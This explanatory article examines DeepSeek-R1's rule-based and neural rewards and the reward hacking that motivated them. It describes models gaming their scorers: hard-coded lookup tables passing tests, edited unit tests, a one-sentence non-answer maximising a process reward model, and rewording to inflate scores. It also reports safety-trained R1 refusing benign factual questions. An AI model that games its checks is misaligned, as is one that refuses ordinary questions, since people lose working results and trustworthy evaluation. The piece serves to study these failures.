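# DeepSeek-R1's rule-based rewards and reward hacking

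## What did DeepSeek decide, and what is reward hacking?

DeepSeek-R1 is a large language model, a neural network that produces text. DeepSeek, a Chinese start-up in Hangzhou, released it in January 2025. It is a reasoning model, so it writes out a long stretch of working (the chain of thought) before answering, and its strengths are mathematics and programming. DeepSeek published the weights, the numbers that make up the trained network, so anyone can download and run the model. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* reported that by September 2025 users had downloaded it 10.9 million times from Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

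DeepSeek trained R1 on problems in maths, coding and logic. A fixed program scored the model's answers, and the training made high-scoring answers more likely. In *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, DeepSeek's own account in Nature, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) report that the company decided against using a second neural network to score these answers. One of its two reasons was reward hacking, in which a model in training gets a high score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring, without doing what the scoring's designers wanted.

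### Training a model on scores

Pre-training teaches a language model to predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection of documents. The resulting base model can plausibly continue almost any text, and post-training then adapts it to answering questions. The supplement to DeepSeek's paper *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025) describes the conventional order of post-training as supervised fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning.

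In supervised fine-tuning, developers collect questions with good answers and train the model to produce similar answers. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model instead writes several answers of its own to each question. Each answer gets a score, and an algorithm adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. DeepSeek's algorithm, GRPO, compares each answer with the others to the same question. This process repeats with new questions for thousands of steps.

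Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models* describes a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. In that article, Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University who reviewed the paper for Nature, explained that if the model makes, say, 15 guesses at a problem and all of them are wrong, the training has no signal to work with. RL of this kind strengthens what the model already does occasionally, so the starting model has to be right some of the time. DeepSeek's early experiments are consistent with this. Models with 7 billion and 16 billion parameters (weights) made no meaningful progress on the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest whose answers are numbers, and only models with 32 billion or more improved substantially. The supplement attributes the small models' failure to a slightly different cause, their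 tendency to repeat themselves as their answers grew longer.

If the model happens to find a shortcut that scores 1, training reinforces it just as it would a sound method.

For open-ended requests, which have no answer key, the score commonly comes from a neural reward model. People compare pairs of answers and mark the better one, and a separate network learns from those comparisons to give higher scores to answers people would prefer. Once trained, it can score far more answers than human annotators could read. An outcome reward model gives one score to the result, while a process reward model scores the steps of the reasoning, so it could in principle penalize a faulty step in a proof that reaches the right conclusion.

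DeepSeek-R1's rule-based rewards use no learned judge. For maths problems, Guo and colleagues required the model to put its final answer in a set format, such as inside a box, and a program checked whether it was correct. For competition coding problems, the system ran the model's code against prepared test cases. Another rule rewards the layout of the response, and DeepSeek adds the two scores together. The program that checks correctness is called the verifier, and training against such checks is generally called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024) uses nearly the same name for a different method, developed at OpenAI, in which a language model grades responses against written rules for safe behaviour and the training adds that grade to a neural reward model's score.

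### Reward hacking

Suppose the task is to write a program that reports whether a year is a leap year, and the verifier tests it on 1900, 2000, 2023 and 2024. Of these, only 2000 and 2024 are leap years, so a program that answers "yes" for those two and "no" for every other year passes all four tests. It gets 2028 wrong, but the verifier gives it the same score as a program that applies the actual rule about centuries and multiples of four. In testing, passing an incorrect program like this is called a false positive.

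Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the idea its first formal definition. They distinguish the true reward, which measures what the designers want, from the proxy reward, which the training actually maximises. Write $\pi$ for a policy (here, the model's way of answering), $J(\pi)$ for the true reward that it earns on average and $\tilde{J}(\pi)$ for the proxy reward. The proxy is hackable if some pair of policies satisfies

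$$\tilde{J}(\pi') > \tilde{J}(\pi) \quad \text{while} \quad J(\pi') < J(\pi).$$

In reward hacking, a change of behaviour raises the score and lowers the quality. Suppose a model's genuine attempts at a leap-year program are right 60% of the time and, for simplicity, pass the tests only when they are right. If the model switches to the four-year lookup table, its average test score rises from 0.6 to 1, but the share of its programs that work falls from 60% to 0%.

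The main result of Skalse and colleagues is that, across the set of all stochastic policies (those that may choose at random among answers), two reward functions that rank policies differently can be free of hacking only if one of them is constant. A constant reward gives every answer the same score, so it trains nothing. The result holds because average reward is a linear function of how often a policy does each thing in each situation. When two such functions point in different directions, some change in policy raises one and lowers the other. The result shows only that such a change exists, and training may never reach the bad policy. But it applies to a test suite as much as to a neural network, since "passes these four tests" and "works" are different functions.

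Some hacks don't depend on gaps in the tests. *AI Finds A Way (2026)* separates cases in which the reward is flawed from cases in which the learning environment is too loosely constrained. The leap-year table is the first kind, because the program follows the scoring rules but the rules are too weak. If the model could instead open and edit the file that holds the tests, the reward might be sound, and the fault would be the model's access to the file. *Sailing by the Stars (2025)*, a survey of reward methods, mentions coding models that subtly modify unit tests (small automatic checks on a piece of code) to pass. Fixing a weak reward takes better tests, whereas fixing a loose environment means tightening its constraints, for example by locking the test file. *AI Finds A Way* adds that the border between the two is fuzzy, because rewards and constraints together specify the task.

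None of these definitions specifies what kind of system does the scoring. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a review for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, treats user ratings as a proxy for helpful conversation and passing unit tests as a proxy for working code. It lists programs that hard-code the expected test results among the common forms of cheating. By this account, R1's rules are proxies too. But a person can read a test suite and see what it leaves out, whereas a neural reward model's weak spots are spread through its weights, so a rule is easier to fix once someone has noticed the flaw.

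### The models and the papers

DeepSeek built R1 on DeepSeek-V3-Base, the pre-trained model behind DeepSeek-V3, which it had released in December 2024. "DeepSeek-V3" without "Base" means the version that has also had conventional post-training. V3 has 671 billion parameters and uses 37 billion of them for each token (a word or a piece of one). It was pre-trained on 14.8 trillion tokens of text from web pages and e-books, mostly in Chinese and English. According to the supplement, some of those web pages contained a significant number of answers written by OpenAI's models, so V3-Base may have absorbed some of their knowledge indirectly, though DeepSeek denies including such text deliberately.

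DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero directly from V3-Base by reinforcement learning, using only rule-based rewards. It skipped the usual supervised stage because it hypothesized that human-defined reasoning patterns might limit what the model explored. During training, R1-Zero's score on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. However, its output was hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese in one chain of thought, and the model did poorly at writing and open-ended questions.

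R1, the model most people have used, had longer and more varied training than R1-Zero. DeepSeek started again from V3-Base, fine-tuned it on thousands of conversational examples, ran reinforcement learning, and fine-tuned it again on a broader collection of data. In a second and final round of reinforcement learning, neural reward models scored general requests and rules scored reasoning problems. Findings about R1-Zero therefore don't automatically apply to R1, or vice versa.

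DeepSeek also released six smaller "distilled" models under the R1 name. It made them by fine-tuning other developers' open models, from the Qwen and Llama families, on data it had prepared with R1. DeepSeek did no reinforcement learning on these models itself, so testing them gives only indirect evidence about the effect of rule-based rewards.

DeepSeek first described this work in a preprint in January 2025. The peer-reviewed version appeared in Nature on 17 September 2025, and Scientific American described R1 as probably the first major language model to go through peer review. In response to the reviewers, DeepSeek reduced its anthropomorphic descriptions of the model and clarified technical points, including the kinds of training data and the model's safety. In January 2026, it replaced the preprint with a revised version that uses the Nature abstract.

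### The decision and its two reasons

In the "Reward design" part of the Nature paper's methods section, Guo and colleagues write that they do not apply neural reward models, whether outcome or process, to reasoning tasks because they observed that "neural reward models are susceptible to reward hacking during large-scale RL". They add that retraining such models takes substantial computing power and complicates the training pipeline. In the January 2025 preprint, DeepSeek wrote only that a neural reward model may suffer from reward hacking when it described the training of R1-Zero. In the preprint's discussion of unsuccessful attempts, however, it wrote that a process reward model inevitably leads to reward hacking, and the Nature supplement repeats that stronger claim.

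The two reasons, reward hacking and the work of retraining a reward model, are connected. A reward model learns from a set of judged answers, but as the language model changes in training, it starts to produce answers unlike any in that set, including some that the reward model scores too highly. The obvious remedy is to judge the new answers and retrain the reward model, so a reward model that couldn't be hacked would need less retraining. But the second reason is also about engineering convenience, and it would favour rules even where a well-maintained reward model would have judged the answers soundly. According to the supplement, the part of DeepSeek's system that computes rule-based rewards also saves GPU memory, because it loads no model there. It is slow, though, and DeepSeek had to run it alongside other stages to hide the delay. The passage on reward design gives no figures for either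 reason, so it doesn't show how much each one mattered.

In their discussion of limitations, Guo and colleagues write that a reward signal becomes *more* susceptible to exploitation when a model assigns it instead of predefined rules. This comparison leaves room for some exploitation of rules. The supplement names two "robust mechanisms for mitigating issues related to reward hacking": rule-based rewards, and a language model that checks an answer against a known correct one. Both use an answer key, but the checker is itself a neural network, so DeepSeek's distinction is not simply one between programs and networks.

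Whether DeepSeek avoided neural reward models and whether its rules prevented reward hacking are separate questions. The evidence for the first is DeepSeek's published description of its training pipeline. Even a complete and truthful description would not settle the second, which depends on the answers the rules accepted and the habits the model learned from them. Settling it requires inspecting accepted answers to see whether the model solved the problems legitimately, or testing the finished model where a shortcut is available and counting how often the model uses it.

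Even in maths, where answer keys are most reliable, scoring only the final answer is not enough, because a model that guesses it gets the same reward as one that derives it. Kambhampati argued in Science News that the training rewards every token leading to a correct answer, including tangents and dead ends. He found it strange to train a model on outcomes alone and then "delude yourself that it learned something about the process".

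## How do R1's accuracy and format rewards work?

For each of R1-Zero's answers, DeepSeek added an accuracy reward, for a correct result, to a format reward, for the required layout. The company's revised preprint, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), gives the formula:

$$\text{Reward}_{\text{rule}} = \text{Reward}_{\text{acc}} + \text{Reward}_{\text{format}}$$

The accuracy and format rewards carry the same weight. In maths, the accuracy reward is 1 if the answer matches the reference and 0 otherwise. DeepSeek doesn't give the size of the format reward. If it is also 1 or 0, a correct answer in the right format scores 2, and an answer that meets only one of the two conditions scores 1. DeepSeek trained R1 on reasoning problems with the same two rewards, plus one for keeping its reasoning in one language.

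### The template and the format reward

During R1-Zero's training, DeepSeek placed every question inside a short fixed text. The text describes a conversation between a user and an assistant, in which the assistant thinks the problem through and then answers. It specifies that the reasoning goes inside one pair of tags (an opening and a closing marker) and the answer inside another. The question comes last, just before the point where the assistant's reply should begin. The format reward encourages the model to put its reasoning inside the reasoning tags, which keeps it separate from the answer and makes it easier to study. DeepSeek writes that it deliberately required only this structure and gave no hints about how to reason.

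A base model needs a template like this because it may otherwise continue a question with more questions instead of answering it. In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave several base models 500 competition problems from the MATH dataset and had another model judge whether each response tried to answer. Without a template, DeepSeek-V3-Base had the lowest answering rate of the models tested, and DeepSeek's template raised it. The same template can also lower accuracy. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small model from another developer, averaged 38.2% across five maths benchmarks with no template and 0.0% with DeepSeek's. The layout requirement therefore affects which answers a model produces at the start of training, and so which ones RL can reinforce.

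### The check in each domain

Guo and colleagues list four kinds of reasoning problem in the supplement, all in Chinese or English.

| Domain | Problems | What the model returns | What earns the accuracy reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | 26,000 | A number, expression or equation | A match with the reference answer |
| Code | 17,000 competition problems, plus 8,000 bug fixes | A program or a corrected program | Passing the tests |
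| Science (STEM) | 22,000 | One of four to eight options | Choosing the correct option |
| Logic | 15,000 | An option or a number | An automatic check of the answer |

The maths problems range from regional contests to international Olympiads. After finding the boxed answer, the program must do more than match its characters against the reference, since $x^2 + 3x - 2$ and $3x - 2 + x^2$ are the same expression. DeepSeek left out mathematical proofs because it is hard to determine whether they are correct.

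The hidden test cases for competition programming also check speed, so a correct program can fail by being too slow. The bug-fixing problems come from real GitHub issues. Each includes a faulty program and unit tests that it partly or completely fails, and the model's corrected version has to pass them all. The table in the supplement lists 17,000 code problems for the two types combined, whereas the text gives 17,000 competition problems plus 8,000 bug fixes. Either way, the bug fixes probably had a limited role, since DeepSeek writes that it did not apply large-scale RL extensively to software engineering tasks because their tests take so long to run.

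Chemistry makes up 46.5% of the science questions, biology 30.7% and physics 15.5%. The questions are multiple choice, so the program only has to compare the model's chosen option with the correct one, but a model that picks at random from four options gets the reward a quarter of the time.

Some of the logic problems are brain-teasers and knowledge-heavy questions from the web, in multiple-choice form. DeepSeek generated the others, including ciphers, deduction puzzles, arithmetic games and questions converted from programming problems and their test cases. Guo and colleagues write that all of them can be evaluated automatically, but they don't describe the check for each puzzle.

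### Where the answers and tests came from

DeepSeek took the maths problems for reinforcement learning only from competitions held before 2023. It also filtered out problems that shared ten consecutive tokens with its evaluation questions, so that the model wouldn't train on the benchmarks. The supplement's description of the data doesn't state who wrote the reference answers or whether anyone checked them.

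For code, Guo and colleagues describe how they made tests for a different dataset, the examples they used to fine-tune R1 before its first round of RL. They collected 5,151 problems from Codeforces and 2,504 from AtCoder, two programming contest sites that don't publish their original test cases. DeepSeek-V2.5, an earlier model, wrote programs to generate candidate tests, including very large inputs meant to make inefficient solutions run out of time. The researchers then discarded any test that correct submissions failed. From the remaining tests, they kept sets that exposed faults in known incorrect submissions.

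This procedure is sensible, but it selects tests based on mistakes in the incorrect submissions DeepSeek had collected, and a model in training may make a mistake that none of them contained. DeepSeek also doesn't state whether the hidden tests for reinforcement learning (RL) came from the same procedure. For maths, DeepSeek used sympy, an algebra library, to compare expressions in the fine-tuning examples, but it doesn't name the tool that computed the rewards in RL.

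### How often the checks err

Guo and colleagues write that R1-Zero's effectiveness depends heavily on how reliable the reward signal is, but their account of the training data gives no error rate for any of the checks. Outsiders can't easily measure one, because DeepSeek's list of releases doesn't include the full training problems or the programs that computed the rewards. It released the weights, the code for running its models and a sample of data. *Why Did I Criticize That AI Paper* introduces a published commentary that faults the Nature paper for opaque disclosure of training data and for problems with reproducibility.

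Researchers have measured the precision and recall of other checkers of this kind. Precision is the share of accepted answers that are correct, and recall is the share of correct answers that are accepted. According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a synthesis of these measurements, rule-based checkers in maths have a precision of at least 0.99 and an average recall of 0.86 to 0.93. They rarely accept a wrong final answer (a false positive), but they reject roughly one correct answer in ten (a false negative).

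*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025) reports that a rule-based checker wrongly rejected 52 answers and wrongly accepted none on 500 MATH problems. In one case, it rejected 0.028672 because the rule expected the equivalent fraction, 448/15625. A language model judging the same problems wrongly accepted 168 answers. This comparison favours DeepSeek's choice of rules if the main concern is false positives.

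The language of a question can also matter, and DeepSeek trained in two languages. *TinyV* (2025) found that differences in language, formatting and notation were the most common causes of false negatives in a public collection of maths problems. The false negative ratio was highest, above 50%, in a subset of Chinese school problems.

Recall drops much further when answers are less uniform. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) tested three rule-based checkers on a more varied set of questions and found recall of 0.35, 0.47 and 0.58, with precision still at 0.98 or higher. DeepSeek's science questions avoid this problem because they are multiple choice, but this format also rewards more lucky guesses.

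None of these figures describes DeepSeek's own checks, which may be better or worse. They also cover final answers in maths and science, so they don't measure how many faulty programs pass a set of tests. The overall error rate may not be the most important number either, because a model can learn to rely on a mistake that a checker makes every time. *Where the Verifier Fails* (2026) cites evidence that verifier errors are systematic rather than random, and that systematic false positives can lead to anything from an early plateau to a collapse in training, depending more on the pattern of errors than on their frequency.

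### From scores to training

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) uses the scores to update the model. The preprint credits DeepSeek researcher Junxiao Song with proposing the algorithm. Song also introduced the rule-based rewards for maths.

For each question, the model writes 16 answers and the rules score them. GRPO then gives each answer an advantage, the number that determines how strongly training pushes the model towards that answer or away from it. If the scores are $r_1, \dots, r_{16}$, the advantage of answer $i$ is

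$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_{16})}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_{16})}$$

where std is the standard deviation, a measure of how spread out the scores are. Above-average answers get a positive advantage and become more likely. Below-average answers get a negative one and become less likely.

Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), an older algorithm, also trains a second network, often about as large as the model itself, to predict the final score from a partial answer. DeepSeek considers this especially hard for long reasoning, since the model may later contradict what it wrote earlier. GRPO doesn't need this network because it compares each answer's score with the group's average.

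The quantity that GRPO maximises for a question $q$ with answers $o_1, \dots, o_G$ (here $G = 16$) is

$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\Big(\min\big(\rho_i A_i,\ \text{clip}(\rho_i, 1-\varepsilon, 1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\big) - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})\Big), \quad \rho_i = \frac{\pi_\theta(o_i \mid q)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(o_i \mid q)}$$

The ratio $\rho_i$ is the answer's likelihood under the model being updated, $\pi_\theta$, divided by its likelihood under the version that wrote it. The clip limits how much a single batch can change the model. For an answer with a positive advantage, raising the ratio above $1+\varepsilon$ doesn't increase the objective any further. In R1's first RL stage, DeepSeek set $\varepsilon$ to 10, so the limit was 11 times the original likelihood. The last term penalises the model for drifting from a reference version of itself. DeepSeek gave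 this penalty a small weight, 0.001, and replaced the reference with the latest model every 400 steps.

Liu and colleagues note that a penalty of this kind usually keeps a model within the range of answers that a neural reward model scores accurately. They argue that a rule-based verifier makes this unnecessary, so training can drop the penalty. The argument is reasonable for a maths answer key, which works the same way however the model changes. It is weaker for a set of tests, because the model can start writing new kinds of wrong program that pass them.

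### A worked example

Suppose every answer has the correct format, and the accuracy score is 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. The format reward then adds the same amount to all 16 scores and to their mean, so it cancels out when the mean is subtracted from each score.

If 4 of the 16 answers pass, the mean is 0.25. The population standard deviation (the version that divides by 16) is $\sqrt{0.25 \times 0.75} \approx 0.433$. Each passing answer gets an advantage of $0.75 / 0.433 \approx 1.73$, and each failing answer gets $-0.25 / 0.433 \approx -0.58$.

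If only one answer passes, the mean falls to 0.0625 and the standard deviation to about 0.242, so the passing answer gets $0.9375 / 0.242 \approx 3.87$. In general, with $k$ passes out of 16, a pass gets $\sqrt{(16-k)/k}$ and a failure gets $-\sqrt{k/(16-k)}$. DeepSeek's formula doesn't specify which version of the standard deviation to use. With the sample version, which divides by 15, a pass would get 1.68 when four answers pass and 3.75 when only one does.

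| Passes out of 16 | Advantage of each pass | Advantage of each failure | Multiplier on the question's whole update |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 3.87 | −0.26 | 0.24 |
| 4 | 1.73 | −0.58 | 0.43 |
| 8 | 1.00 | −1.00 | 0.50 |
| 15 | 0.26 | −3.87 | 0.24 |
| 16 | 0 | none | 0 |

If a problem is too hard for the model to solve in any of its 16 answers, an accurate verifier scores them all 0 and the model learns nothing from the question. But if the verifier wrongly accepts one answer, that answer receives an advantage of 3.87, the highest possible in a group of 16. The other 15 receive −0.26 each, including any that were on the right track. The same false positive would have received only 0.88 alongside eight correct answers. GRPO therefore reinforces each false positive most strongly when the model can't solve the problem. Even a rare shortcut can be rewarded this way, since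 one that appears in 1% of answers will turn up at least once in about 15% of groups.

The last column of the table makes the danger look somewhat smaller. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) proves that when answers are scored 0 or 1, a question's whole update equals the standard deviation of the group's scores times the difference between the average direction of the passing answers and that of the failing ones. A lone pass therefore moves the model about half as much as an even split would, if that difference is the same size. Liu and colleagues object to dividing by the standard deviation because it gives extra weight to very easy and very hard questions. Under Bay and Yearick's formula, a lone pass without the division would move the model only about a quarter as much as an even split.

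False negatives follow the same arithmetic. Suppose 15 answers pass and the verifier rejects the sixteenth, which is correct but gives a decimal where the rule requires a fraction. That answer gets −3.87, so training pushes the model hard towards the notation the verifier accepts. This loses some signal, but it's much less worrying than teaching the model a trick for passing without solving the problem.

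### R1-Zero's training run

R1-Zero trained for 10,400 steps. Each step used 32 questions with 16 answers per question, for a total of about 5.3 million answers. Training took about 198 hours on 512 Nvidia H800 chips. DeepSeek estimates the cost at $202,000, assuming a rental price of $2 per chip per hour.

According to DeepSeek, the 10,400 steps were 1.6 passes through the training data, which implies about 208,000 different questions. The supplement's table lists only 80,000 reasoning problems, or 88,000 with the separate bug fixes. Guo and colleagues don't explain the difference in their account of the data, so the table may not list everything R1-Zero trained on.

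DeepSeek at first limited each answer to 32,768 tokens. After step 8,200 it doubled the limit to 65,536, and it credits this change with a jump in performance and answer length. By the end of the run, accuracy on the 2024 AIME reached 77.9%, and taking the most common of several answers to each problem raised it to 86.7%. On the hardest MATH problems, accuracy rose from about 55% to 90%.

These gains are good evidence that the rewards taught the model to solve problems. Each AIME answer is a specific number, which leaves little room to trick the checker, and the 2024 questions are newer than the competitions that supplied the training problems. DeepSeek concedes that its filter can't detect paraphrased questions, so some contamination is possible, mainly in benchmarks released before 2024. However, AIME answers are scored by their final result, as in training, so the scores don't show whether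 the reasoning improved as much.

### What the rules don't check

In the preprint, DeepSeek writes that R1-Zero's reward depends only on the correctness of the final answer, "without imposing constraints on the reasoning process itself". The format rule requires reasoning tags but doesn't check the text between them. Kambhampati's complaint that dead ends get rewarded follows from GRPO, which applies the same advantage to every token of an answer. If four answers pass, a mistaken step in one of them gets the same advantage, 1.73, as the step that solved the problem.

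This makes it hard to tell which parts of the model's reasoning are useful. During training, R1-Zero's use of words such as "wait", "mistake" and "check" rose five- to sevenfold, and DeepSeek presents this as the model learning to reflect. Liu and colleagues found that DeepSeek-V3-Base already reflected in this way before any RL. R1-Zero did so more often, but they observed that more reflection did not necessarily mean higher accuracy.

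They also suggest that the answers may grow longer partly as a side effect of the algorithm. The version of GRPO they analyse divides each answer's contribution by its length, so a long wrong answer gets a smaller penalty per token than a short one, which favours longer wrong answers. The formula in DeepSeek's preprint doesn't include that division, so it's unclear how far this applies to R1-Zero.

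The code rules have a similar gap. The tests compare a program's output with the expected output and measure its running time, so a lookup table like the one for leap years would earn the full accuracy reward if it covered the test cases.

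## Why did DeepSeek distrust neural reward models, and where did it still use them?

DeepSeek considered neural reward models riskier than rules for problems with checkable answers, although rules can also fail, as when a lookup table passes every test. It still trained R1 against two neural reward models and used a language model as a judge to choose some of R1's training examples.

### R1's four stages

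The scoring differed between R1's two stages of fine-tuning and two of RL. The table follows the account in *DeepSeek-R1*.

| Stage | Data | What scored or selected the answers |
|---|---|---|
| First fine-tuning | Thousands of long worked solutions | Rules kept solutions with a correct result and a readable layout |
| First RL | Maths, code, science and logic problems | Rules for accuracy, format and language consistency |
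| Second fine-tuning | About 600,000 reasoning examples and 200,000 others | Rules for reasoning examples, with DeepSeek-V3 as judge for some |
| Second RL (1,700 steps) | Reasoning problems and general requests | Rules for reasoning problems; helpfulness and safety models for general requests, in the last 400 steps only |

DeepSeek did the first fine-tuning mainly to make the model's answers pleasant to read. It sampled several solutions per problem from R1-Zero, kept the correct and readable ones, and had annotators rewrite some of them in a conversational style. A language model then rewrote more examples in that style, and people checked the results.

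In the first RL stage, DeepSeek added a reward for language consistency because the model's reasoning often mixed languages. The score is the proportion of words in the chain of thought that belong to the target language. Like the accuracy and format rewards, it is a fixed rule, but it is the only one of the three that depends on the words of the reasoning. In a test on a distilled model with 7 billion parameters, consistency stayed stable during RL with the reward but gradually deteriorated without it. Maths scores were comparable with the reward, and coding scores fell slightly, which DeepSeek accepted to make the output more readable.

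DeepSeek adds this score to the accuracy score, so it can determine the whole update when every answer in a group is wrong. Suppose 15 wrong answers are entirely in English and a sixteenth, also wrong, has a tenth of its words in Chinese. The accuracy scores cancel out, and GRPO divides the small differences that remain by their standard deviation, which is also small. The mixed answer gets an advantage of −3.87 and each of the others gets 0.26, so training reinforces 15 wrong answers because they are entirely in English.

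For the second fine-tuning, DeepSeek had the model from the first RL stage write several solutions to each of many problems, and kept the correct ones. It then fine-tuned V3-Base on those solutions. The released R1 therefore learned from the first RL stage's text but did not inherit its weights, so any bad habit from that stage could reach R1 only if it showed up in the solutions DeepSeek kept.

Some of the new problems were unsuitable for rules, so DeepSeek gave DeepSeek-V3 the question, the reference answer and the model's answer, and asked it to label the model's answer correct or incorrect. The prompt defines a correct answer as one that matches the reference in both reasoning and conclusion, which is stricter than a rule that checks only the boxed result. It defines an incorrect answer as one with major errors, so an answer with a small slip fits neither definition. But DeepSeek used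 these labels to filter answers, which gives a model less opportunity to exploit the judge than using them as a reward would. The filtered answers came from one fixed version of the model, whereas in RL the model keeps updating and can drift towards whatever the judge wrongly accepts.

### The helpfulness and safety models

In the second RL stage, DeepSeek added 66,000 questions on helpfulness, including creative writing, editing and role-play, and 12,000 on harmlessness. These questions have no answer key, and a separate neural reward model scored each kind.

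DeepSeek trained the helpfulness model on 66,000 preference pairs, each with two answers to the same request and one marked as better. A language model judged such pairs, and DeepSeek published the prompt it used. The prompt tells the judge to write its own answer first, compare both candidates with it, and then give one of five verdicts, from a clear win for one answer to a clear win for the other. The helpfulness score is therefore one model's estimate of another model's verdicts, which may differ from what users want.

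The safety model learned from 106,000 labelled prompts. DeepSeek had the helpfulness model score only the final summary, so that its preferences would interfere as little as possible with the reasoning. The safety model scores both the reasoning and the summary, because harmful content can appear in either.

DeepSeek trained the helpfulness model on sequences of up to 8,192 tokens but set no length limit when using it to score answers, so it could have to score answers longer than any it was trained on. This probably mattered little, since R1's summaries averaged 689 tokens on ArenaHard, a benchmark of open-ended requests.

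DeepSeek couldn't replace the neural reward models with rules, because no fixed program can determine whether a poem is good. Instead, it used their preference rewards only in the last 400 of the stage's 1,700 steps, explaining that training on this signal for too many steps may lead to reward hacking.

Safety training lowered R1's score on a Chinese benchmark of short factual questions. R1 scored 63.7%, below DeepSeek-V3's 68.0%. According to *DeepSeek-R1*, this was mainly because R1 refused certain questions after safety RL, and it could have scored over 70% without that training. DeepSeek doesn't call this reward hacking, but refusing is an easy way to avoid an unsafe answer, so a scorer that checks only for harm will tend to favour it.

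Some evidence suggests that the helpfulness rewards did no serious damage. On 24 January 2025, R1 tied for first with OpenAI's o1 and Google's Gemini-Exp-1206 in Chatbot Arena's style-adjusted ranking, which is based on people's votes between anonymous answers. R1 also beat DeepSeek-V3 on ArenaHard, by 92.3 to 85.5, but GPT-4 Turbo was the judge, so the score could reflect some of the same biases as a reward model's. Both results also reflect the other changes between V3 and R1.

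### DeepSeek's own observation

DeepSeek's published evidence of reward hacking is one paragraph and one figure in the supplement, both about the helpfulness reward model. During training against this model, the reward rose while performance on Codeforces, a programming contest site, fell. The text doesn't give the size of the drop, the step at which it began or the length of the run. According to DeepSeek, a reward model with systematic biases teaches the language model to write answers that score well but differ from what people prefer, and the damage can show up in tasks that require complex reasoning.

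The figure is a good reason to limit the preference rewards to 400 steps, but it is weaker evidence of reward hacking in the strict sense defined by Skalse and colleagues, where the proxy reward rises and the true reward falls. For a helpfulness model, the true reward is how helpful people find the answers, but the figure plots Codeforces performance. Training on general requests could erode a model's programming skill even if every helpfulness score were accurate, because it changes the same weights the model uses for code. To distinguish between these explanations, DeepSeek would need human ratings of answers from the same run.

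The January 2025 preprint of *DeepSeek-R1* uses the more tentative "may suffer" and has no section on reward hacking. The later version makes a firmer claim and adds evidence, but the claim is about reasoning tasks and the evidence is about general requests. DeepSeek gives no results from a neural grader for maths or code in its passage on reward design, its section on reward hacking or its account of failed attempts.

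### Process reward models

That account of failed attempts, in the January 2025 preprint, is the closest DeepSeek comes to describing neural scoring of reasoning. It lists three difficulties with process reward models. First, it is hard to define a single step in general reasoning. Second, it is hard to tell whether an intermediate step is correct, since automatic labels may be poor and human labelling doesn't scale. Third, DeepSeek repeats its general objections about retraining and reward hacking, but here it writes that a process reward model "inevitably" leads to hacking. DeepSeek found such models good at choosing among finished answers and guiding a search, but judged the benefit limited compared with the computation they required in large-scale RL.

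The word "inevitably" is stronger than the rest of DeepSeek's account, which begins by saying that its failures don't prove these methods can't work. DeepSeek cites *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* by Gao, Schulman and Hilton in support. According to *Reward Under Attack* (Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues, 2026), that study found that larger reward models delayed the decline in true performance but did not prevent it. The 2026 paper presents its own experiments as extending this work to process reward models.

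DeepSeek also tried Monte Carlo tree search, which explores many partial solutions and uses a neural value model to pick out promising ones. It says the method failed because of the enormous number of possible continuations and the difficulty of training a sufficiently precise value model, not because of reward hacking.

Tiwari and colleagues ran the kind of experiment for which DeepSeek published no data. They used GRPO to train a small language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, on AIME 2024 problems, with a process reward model's score as the only reward. They did this with two reward models. Skywork-o1-Open-PRM-1.5B estimates at each step how likely the solution is to succeed, and the researchers used its estimate at the final step. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B is meant to identify the first mistake, so they used its lowest score for any step.

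With the Skywork scorer, the reward rose from about 0.1 to over 0.8, while accuracy never exceeded 4%. To see what the model had learned, the researchers rephrased its solutions to new problems without changing the mathematics. The average reward fell from 0.641 to 0.472, compared with 0.246 for the model before training. Wording alone therefore accounted for 0.169 of the 0.395 gain, or 43%.

With the Qwen scorer, the reward reached 1.0 within 100 steps and accuracy dropped to 0%. The model had learned to answer every problem with a single sentence saying it would solve the problem step by step. That sentence contains no mistake, so the scorer didn't penalise it. GRPO can't correct this, because identical answers all get an advantage of zero.

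The same scorer had looked robust in an earlier test, in which the researchers searched for strings of up to 100 tokens that would raise the scores of flawed solutions. The best string raised the average score from 0.237 to 0.954 on the small Skywork scorer, but on the Qwen scorer the average fell from 0.658 to 0.437. Each result rests on only eight solutions, but ordinary RL exposed a weakness in the Qwen scorer that the deliberate search had missed. Checking a reward model before training may therefore be a poor guide to how it will hold up during training.

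The low accuracy in this experiment doesn't show that a rule would have taught the model more, because AIME problems are very hard for a model of this size. DeepSeek's own models with 7 and 16 billion parameters made no meaningful progress on them with rule-based rewards. The rising reward is more informative, because a rule that compares final answers with a key would have kept the reward close to the accuracy. In a separate experiment summarised in *Checking the Checkers*, *VeriGate* (Agrawal, Liu and Huang, 2026) used a process reward model to reward outcomes on GSM8K, a set of school word problems that its model could often solve. Accuracy fell from 71% to 31%.

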